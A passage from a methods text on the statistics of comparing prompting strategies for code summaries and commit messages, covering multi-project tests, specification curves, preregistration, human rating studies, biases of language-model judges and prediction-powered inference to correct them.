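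The method is more useful for projects. Ahmed and Devanbu tested in eight projects whether examples from the same project improved code summaries. Four of their p-values were below 0.05, but that count doesn't guarantee how many effects are real. The third smallest p-value was 0.03, and (8 − 3 + 1) × 0.03 = 0.18, which is above 0.05, so by this formula the data can't establish an effect in more than two projects.

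Dror and colleagues describe a second formula, based on Fisher's method, which is often more powerful but requires independent data sets. It leaves out the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest:

−2 × Σ ln(p), compared with a chi-squared distribution with 2 × (N − u + 1) degrees of freedom

For u = 4, the remaining p-values in Ahmed and Devanbu's table are 0.04, 0.08, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.28. The statistic is 20.6 with 10 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.024. For u = 5, p is 0.077. If the projects are independent, we can conclude that same-project examples raised BLEU in at least four of the eight.

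We can't say which four projects have an effect. Identifying individual projects requires a correction such as Holm's, which raises one project's p-value from 0.03 to 0.18, above the significance threshold. Several moderately small p-values can together show that an effect is common without proving it in any one project. Dror and colleagues likewise found that the estimated number of data sets with an effect can exceed the number that a researcher can identify.

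This count also differs from a signed-rank test over the eight projects, which concerns the typical effect in a wider population. If a strategy helped in four projects and harmed the other four, the count would be four, but the signed-rank test might show no difference.

### Showing every defensible analysis

Even with one metric, a researcher has to choose a software version, a way of cleaning the text, a weighting of the projects and a test. A specification curve plots the results of all reasonable combinations, sorted by estimated effect size, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each result. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on a single choice.

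For example, applying three metrics and three tests to the eight projects gives nine p-values. Only two are below 0.05, and both are for ROUGE-L, so the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of metric.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) applied a similar idea to a language-model judge. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under all eight combinations of three choices: the judging criteria, a description of the task, and whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or returned only a label. A score above 50 favours the first model. All four versions with reasoning scored between 52.9 and 53.9, while the four label-only versions scored between 49.3 and 50. The criteria and the task description hardly changed the score, but returning only a label removed the first model's lead. Reporting just one of the eight versions would have hidden this difference. The label-only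 instructions also dropped some other steps, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

The analyses in a specification curve reuse the same texts, so eight significant results out of ten aren't eight independent confirmations. To test the whole curve, a researcher can repeatedly swap the strategies' labels in randomly chosen projects, rerun every analysis, and check how often the median effect is as large as the observed one. The curve also depends on which analyses the researcher considers defensible. For example, adding six versions of BLEU to one good measure of content would mean that most of the results measure word overlap. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance.

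### Fixing the plan before scoring

Preregistration means depositing a dated analysis plan in a public archive before seeing the results. For a comparison of prompting strategies, the plan should contain:

- the hypothesis and the exact prompts and model settings;
- the primary metric, or the rule for combining several, with software versions and text cleaning;
- the family of tests and the correction;
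- the unit of analysis, the weights of the projects and the test;
- the smallest difference that would matter.

The researcher can still run analyses that aren't in the plan. If they notice afterwards that few-shot prompting helps mainly with short diffs, they can report this as an exploratory finding that needs a new test.

A registration date alone is weaker protection here than in a medical trial, because the commits are already public and a researcher can generate and score thousands of messages in an afternoon before registering anything. Setting some projects aside is a more practical safeguard. The researcher refines the prompts and chooses the metric on the other projects, registers the plan, and then runs it once on the projects set aside. This reduces the sample size, and eight projects may be too few to divide. Projects or commits that appear after the registration date provide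 stronger protection, because nobody could have scored them beforehand.

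## Can human raters or a language-model judge settle the question?

Human ratings can show which of two conflicting metrics to believe, because people can compare a commit message with the code change itself. A language model can rate far more messages than people can, but its errors may favour one strategy, so its scores need correcting with a sample of human ratings.

### A small human study

Zeng and colleagues' study is a good model. Six developers first rated the same 50 samples independently, then met to discuss their differences and agree on how to apply the criteria. Working alone, they then rated the other 750 messages. They could open each project's repository, and they saw the messages in random order without knowing whether a programmer or a model had written them. They rated what changed and why as separate criteria. Zeng and colleagues left out conciseness and expressiveness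 because generated messages had averaged over 4.8 out of 5 on both in an earlier study, which leaves little room to tell two strategies apart.

To compare two prompting strategies, the researcher should draw items at random from the main experiment. If the researcher chose only the commits on which ROUGE-L and sentence cosine disagree, the result would apply only to those commits. The same people should rate both texts for an item, so that a rater's strictness cancels in the paired difference. The researcher should analyze the ratings with the same unit and test as the metrics, and name one criterion in advance as decisive.

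For a fixed number of ratings, more items usually help more than more raters. If n items each have k raters, the variance of the average rating is

(variance of quality + rater variance ÷ k) ÷ n

where rater variance is the disagreement among people about the same text. In Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, a study of summaries and answers to questions, the two variances were about equal for most rating questions. If both are 1, then 100 ratings give a variance of 0.020 with one rater for each of 100 items, and 0.030 with two raters for each of 50. However, a study needs some overlap between raters to measure their agreement, and the verdict of a single rater may reflect that person's taste.

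Better questions also reduce rater variance. Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit a summary until it was acceptable, then counted the edits. The ratio of rater variance to quality variance was about a third of the ratio for ratings of overall quality, but the price rose from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

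It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses on a rating scale.

A study of 50 commits can reliably detect only fairly large differences. If the paired rating differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a study of 50 independent commits has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 0.32 points. Many differences between prompts will be smaller than that.

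### How a language model scores text

A language-model judge receives a prompt with the rating criteria, the input and the text to rate, and returns a score. The researcher can include the human-written reference or leave it out. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, tried both. Their prompt told GPT-4 to act as a code reviewer and included four rated examples. On 300 summaries of Java code, its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the ratings of 15 people, whether or not the prompt included the reference. Scoring without a reference is useful for commit messages, whose references are often poor.

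The figure of 0.82 is probably inflated, because the summaries came from older systems of very uneven quality, which makes them easier for any measure to rank. One version of BLEU reached 0.58 on the same summaries, whereas BLEU's correlation with ratings of what changed was only 0.08 in the study by Zeng and colleagues.

A judge can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the text. In one of Wu and Wan's examples, a method called two functions, `po` and `pln`. The generated summary said that the method printed its input followed by a newline, and the judge gave it full marks for consistency with the code, although the snippet did not define either function.

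Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate generated commit messages without a reference. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation with the average of six developers' ratings of 0.65 for how well the messages described what changed and 0.78 for how well they explained why, well above any similarity metric. The researchers call this human-level because pairs of developers had similar correlations with each other. But the average of six people's ratings contains less random error than one person's, so it is easier to match. The correlation between two developers' ratings of what changed averaged 0.67. If all six were equally reliable, one developer's correlation with the average of the other five would be about 0.78, so GPT-4 was somewhat worse than a typical developer at rating what changed and about as good at rating why.

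### Length, position and self-preference

Arawjo cites evidence that language-model judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, to their own output, and, when they compare two answers, to the one in a particular position. Position bias is the easiest of the three to reduce, by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

Self-preference could lead a judge to favour zero-shot prompting even when both strategies use the same model, because few-shot examples make the model write more like the programmers and less like itself. A preference for longer text could also favour zero-shot prompting, since short examples lead to short messages. Both biases could have contributed to Sun and colleagues' result, in which a GPT-4 judge scored few-shot summaries below zero-shot ones in most comparisons.

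The evidence of self-preference in scoring commit messages is limited. Zeng and colleagues found 25 pairs of messages, one by a programmer and one by a model, that the developers had scored equally for describing what changed. GPT-4 scored the model-written messages 0.32 points higher on average. For 40 pairs that the developers had scored equally for explaining the reasons for the change, GPT-4 gave both kinds the same average score.

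### Changing the judge's instructions

In Yorke's comparison of two models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, individual verdicts were much less stable than the average score. An outcome here is a win for either model or a tie:

| Change to the judge | Change in average score (0–100) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, same instructions run again | About 1 | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% |
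| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 38.3% |

All the GPT-4.1 runs used a temperature of zero, which is meant to minimize randomness. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average, so a researcher looking only at the average would have missed them. Asking for the verdict alone had a more systematic effect, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

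Repeated runs help with the random part. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each message three times and averaged the scores. In about 75% of pairs of runs, a message got exactly the same score for what changed, and in 3% the scores differed by more than one point. Their instructions mattered too. When GPT-4 rated the two criteria in separate prompts without examples or reasoning steps, its correlation with the developers on the reasons for a change was 0.58. Rating both in one prompt with reasoning steps raised it to 0.78. (These figures are for the programmers' own messages.)

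Researchers should fix the judge's prompt before the main experiment, just as they would fix BLEU's settings. Trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives a significant difference creates the same problem as choosing a metric that way.

### Prompting strategies for judges of counterspeech

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, November 2026) used the tests described earlier to compare three strategies for prompting a judge. Twelve open-weight models assessed replies that challenge hateful posts. Experts had rated 1,400 such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing. The zero-shot prompt defined the quality to be rated, the few-shot prompt added rated examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt added a series of evaluation questions. The models could return only a score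 or label, so the chain-of-thought condition didn't include written reasoning.

The models either scored one reply on a scale or chose the better of two, with ties allowed. These are the average kappas with the experts:

| Format | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Friedman p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply on a scale | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.23 |
| Two replies to the same post | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.079 | < 0.001 |
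| Two replies to different posts | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.41 |

For replies to the same post, zero-shot prompting did significantly better than few-shot prompting (signed-rank test, p = 0.012). Zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). Holm's correction for these two follow-up tests would raise the first p-value only to 0.024. Still, a difference of 0.019 in kappa has little practical value when agreement is this low.

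The tests treat 48 combinations of model and quality as separate observations, but all of them use the same 454 pairs of replies to 269 posts, and the 12 models come from six families. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these posts than about counterspeech in general. Alali and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap for individual kappas, resampling posts together with all their replies. They could have used the same method to compute a confidence interval for the average difference between strategies.

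Alali and colleagues also used the bootstrap to compare two response formats. For Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence judgments, kappa was 0.245 when the model chose directly between two replies and 0.353 when they derived its choices from the scores it had given each reply separately. The interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.16, excludes zero. Across all models and prompts, however, neither format was significantly better.

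The low agreement could have several causes. Four of the models gave the lowest score to every reply in 47 of their 48 configurations. Also, 95% of the experts' coherence scores were 1 or 2, which left few differences for a judge to detect. The study used older open models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

The language-model judges agreed with each other much more than with the experts. On the coherence of replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but 0.21 with the experts. Several judges can therefore nearly all agree and still be wrong, much as BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR can agree because they count the same words.

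### How high agreement can accompany false positives

Many researchers check a language-model judge against a small set of human ratings, report good agreement, and then run their significance tests on the judge's scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false positives, and for several measures of agreement the false-positive risk was highest when agreement looked excellent.

On five-point scales, the risk of a false positive peaked when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the nominal 5% only above 0.99. This held for both quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most, and the intraclass correlation, which also measures how closely scores match. For continuous scores, the risk rose steadily with Pearson's correlation. For yes-or-no ratings, the risk fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives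 about 37% of the time.

The cause is the judge's bias towards one strategy. Agreement depends mostly on whether the judge can tell good items from bad ones, so adding a small bonus to one strategy's scores hardly affects it. Reducing the judge's random error raises agreement, but it also makes a significance test more likely to detect the bonus.

For example, suppose two strategies are equally good and a judge adds 0.2 points to every few-shot text. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, the two texts for an item differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are 400 items. The false-positive rate then depends on the judge's random error:

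| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Correlation with quality | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | Over 99% |

Without the bonus, the rate would be 5% in every row. The risk eventually falls because agreement close to 1, on a measure that requires scores to match exactly, leaves no room for a bonus.

Arawjo also demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the average score of six language models agreed with the human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial. But the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because the models overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

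### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a sample of human ratings to remove the judge's bias. For a paired comparison, let J be the judge's score for the few-shot text minus its score for the zero-shot text, and let H be the same difference in human ratings. The judge scores all N items, and people rate both texts for n of them.

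1. For every item, H = J + (H − J). The average of H over all N items is therefore the average of J plus the average gap between people and the judge.
2. The researcher knows the average of J, because the judge has scored every item.
3. The average gap is unknown, but the n items with human ratings provide an estimate of it. If the researcher chose those items at random, the estimate is unbiased.
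4. Adding the two gives the corrected difference:

corrected difference = average of J over N items + average of (H − J) over n items

Suppose the judge scores few-shot prompting 0.30 points higher on average over 500 commits. On a random sample of 50, people score it 0.05 points higher and the judge 0.28 points higher, so the average gap is 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23. Adding this gap to the judge's difference over all 500 gives a corrected difference of 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 points. If the judge gave few-shot texts a constant bonus, it would raise the 0.30 and lower the −0.23 by the same amount, so the bonus would cancel, whatever its cause.

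Subtracting the estimated bias from every score and then testing all 500 would give too narrow an interval, because the bias is estimated from only 50 commits. If the human-rated items are separate from the others, the variance of the corrected difference is Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this result for yes-or-no labels and proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

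An inaccurate judge could make the gap so variable that the human ratings alone would be more precise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

average of H over n items + λ × (average of J over N items − average of J over n items)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The term in brackets shows how far the human-rated sample departs from the full set in the judge's scores. The best weight is r × SD(H) ÷ SD(J), where r is the correlation between H and J. With that weight, when the human-rated items are a random subset of the N items, the variance is

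(Var(H) ÷ n) × (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

Human ratings alone have a variance of Var(H) ÷ n, so the judge increases the effective number of human ratings by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

For r² = 0.4, n = 50 and N = 500, this is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.56, so the 50 rated commits give as much information as about 78 would without judge scores. Unlimited judge scores would raise that only to 83.

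This gain is modest. The developers in Zeng and colleagues' study needed about six days to rate 800 messages, so rating both texts for 28 more commits would take each of them less than half a day. At this scale, collecting more ratings may be easier than building and checking a judge. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if r² is at least about 0.4 and considers it not worth the trouble below 0.2. At r² = 0.6, the factor in this example rises to 2.17.

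The relevant r is the correlation between paired differences. It may be lower than a correlation across different commits, such as the 0.65 in the study by Zeng and colleagues.

The method also has conditions:

- The researcher must choose the items for human rating at random and have people rate both strategies' texts for each one.
- Nobody may use those items to adjust the judge's prompt, even informally, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.
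- There should be at least 30 human-rated items. Arawjo's software gives no corrected results below 15.
- The human ratings must be sound, since the correction moves the result towards whatever the raters thought.

Arawjo corrected nine standard tests in this way, including the signed-rank test, and their false-positive rates stayed close to 5% across simulations with biased and noisy judges. For the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 repetitions with different random samples, the corrected test found a difference between topics only 5% of the time.

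The correction can also uncover a real difference. In a synthetic example with 60 items, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge's scores favored longer feedback and showed a difference of −0.08. Correcting the estimate with human ratings of 15 items gave 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's intraclass correlation with the human ratings was 0.83, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

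A claim about projects in general still requires enough projects. People can rate a random sample of commits from each project. The researcher can then calculate a corrected difference for each project, using the same weight for all of them, and test those differences. Their spread across projects will include the uncertainty from having only a few human ratings in each.

### Applying the correction to a similarity metric

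J could also be a paired difference in METEOR or BERTScore, because the derivation does not require it to come from a language model. In that case, λ would convert the metric's units into rating points, and the result would estimate the difference in human ratings without the metric's bias toward copied phrases.

Chaganty and colleagues used essentially this method in 2018, with metrics such as ROUGE-L. It reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13%. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same metric and ratings can guarantee a lower variance. When the metric has scored very many texts, the gain is

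(1 + γ) ÷ (1 + γ − ρ²)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with quality and γ is rater variance divided by the variance of quality. If people never disagreed, a correlation of 0.71 would halve the number of ratings needed. If γ is 1, as it roughly was for many of their questions, even a perfect metric would do no better than halve it.

The correlations for commit messages suggest a similarly small benefit. METEOR's correlation of 0.42 with ratings of what changed gives r² = 0.18, so 50 rated commits out of 500 would be as informative as about 59 without the metric. BLEU's correlation of 0.08 would add almost nothing to the 50. When a metric is weak, the correction prevents it from misleading the researcher, but nearly all the evidence comes from the human ratings.

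Combining several measures could raise r². *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 100 human ratings to fit a weighted combination of existing metrics and criteria scored by a language model. On sentence simplification, the only one of its five main tasks with references, the best existing metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 with human ratings. Two plain language-model judges reached 0.27 and 0.29, and the combinations reached 0.32. Ratings used to choose the weights can't also be used to correct the bias, so a small study would have to split its ratings between the two.

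### Why similarity metrics are still worth calculating

Similarity metrics cost less than a language-model judge. Zeng and colleagues paid about $0.08 per message for GPT-4's ratings. At that price, rating all 16,976 messages in the study by Ren and colleagues once would cost nearly $1,400. Newer judges may cost less, but BLEU costs almost nothing, so a researcher can recalculate it after every change to a prompt.

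Similarity metrics are also repeatable. The same text, reference and software settings give the same BLEU score every time, while a fifth of the outcomes from Yorke's judge changed between identical runs. Other researchers can check a published BLEU score years later if they have the texts and settings.

A judge that runs on a company's servers may change or disappear. Wu and Wan's team ran several experiments with `text-davinci-003` and reported that the provider had replaced it by January 2024. Changes are harder to demonstrate while a model remains available. When Yorke repeated a May run in August under the same model name, about 19% of outcomes changed, no more than between runs on a single day in October. Researchers can avoid both problems by saving a copy of an open-weight judge. Alali and colleagues excluded closed models because of concerns about replication. Embedding metrics need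 the same precaution because they also depend on a particular neural network.
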